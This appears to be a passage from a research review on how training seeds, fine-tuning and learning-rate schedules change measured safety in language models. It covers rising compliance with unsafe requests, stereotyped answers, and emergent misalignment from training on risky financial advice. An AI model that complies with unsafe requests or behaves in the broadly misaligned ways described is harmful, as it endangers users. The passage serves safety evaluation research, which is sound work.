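Developers of the largest models also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, whereas Chang and colleagues left out the final reinforcement learning stages of the recipe they followed, which contained no safety data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding documents about aligned or misaligned AI between pretraining and post-training, in models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. On tests unlike the training data, additional reinforcement learning affected alignment more than the documents did. Heavy reinforcement learning might likewise override some differences between pretraining runs, though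 it could also introduce new ones.

### Fine-tuning the same model with different seeds

Many developers fine-tune someone else's finished model for their own purposes. All their runs share the same pretraining, so Chang's results suggest they will show similar patterns of refusal. The overall failure rate can still vary a good deal.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two sets of harmless questions and answers, five times each with different random seeds. They then measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case. The largest difference between seeds was in a Llama model with 1 billion weights after four passes through one dataset, where the share ranged from 73% to 82%.

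Part of this range is noise, because the models generated their responses partly at random. With 440 requests, that randomness could produce a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, so the results of five equally safe models would typically span no more than 5 points. The 9-point range is probably too wide to be all noise, but it is the widest of many that Fraser and colleagues measured.

Differences between seeds can hide the effect of another setting. When Fraser and colleagues allowed more randomness in the Llama models' answers, the models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average. But the results for the two randomness settings overlapped so much that someone who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite.

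A much larger model shows similar variation in a side effect of its training. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight model to write shorter, plainer answers in Korean. Han then gave it 8,139 questions about social groups that contained too little information to answer. The correct response was "unknown", but the model sometimes gave a stereotyped answer.

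Across three seeds, the share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, so the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest. Measuring the same model twice changed the result by only 0.013 points, so the seeds did produce different models. However, many of the questions share the same wording, and once Han allowed for this, two of the three increases were too small to distinguish from zero.

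A shift in the same direction across three seeds is weak evidence by itself. If the fine-tuning had no effect and each seed were equally likely to move the result up or down, all three would move it the same way a quarter of the time. Han's comparison group strengthens the evidence, because three models trained on the same prompts with ordinary long answers all moved the other way, by 1.17 to 1.30 points. Even so, if the six runs differed only by chance, the two groups would separate completely in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10% of the time. The size of the gap between the groups is better evidence than the shared direction within them.

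In another version, Han trained the model on short answers that kept their cautious phrases and clarifying questions. The share of questions the model tried to answer changed by −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 percentage points across three seeds. With only one seed, Han could have reported a clear increase or a clear decrease.

### Searching for a better solution with learning schedules

The differences between runs so far have been accidental, but Zhang and colleagues tried to create useful ones in their emergent misalignment experiment with risky financial advice. They used five learning rate schedules, some of which repeatedly returned to large steps. Large steps late in training might move a run from one basin to another where the model behaves better.

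To find such a run, they looked at pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. They recorded the largest difference in score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest differences were 16–17 points with only 24 test questions, but shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points with 200 or more.

We'd expect this shrinkage from luck. Scores on a short test are noisy, and picking the largest of many differences favours pairs where noise inflated the difference. A developer who trained dozens of models and kept the one that did best on 24 questions would overestimate that model for the same reason.

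Otherwise, the models that had learned the bad advice more thoroughly tended to behave worse in general. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, training loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment, which may be why none of the schedules avoided the broad kind.

The search covered one model and one dataset, and every run started from the same weights. Chang and colleagues found that models built on the same pretraining run keep very similar refusal profiles, so the shared starting point may have limited how much Zhang's runs could differ. The experiment suggested earlier, in which separately pretrained models learn the same harmful advice, would also test whether a better-behaved solution is reachable.
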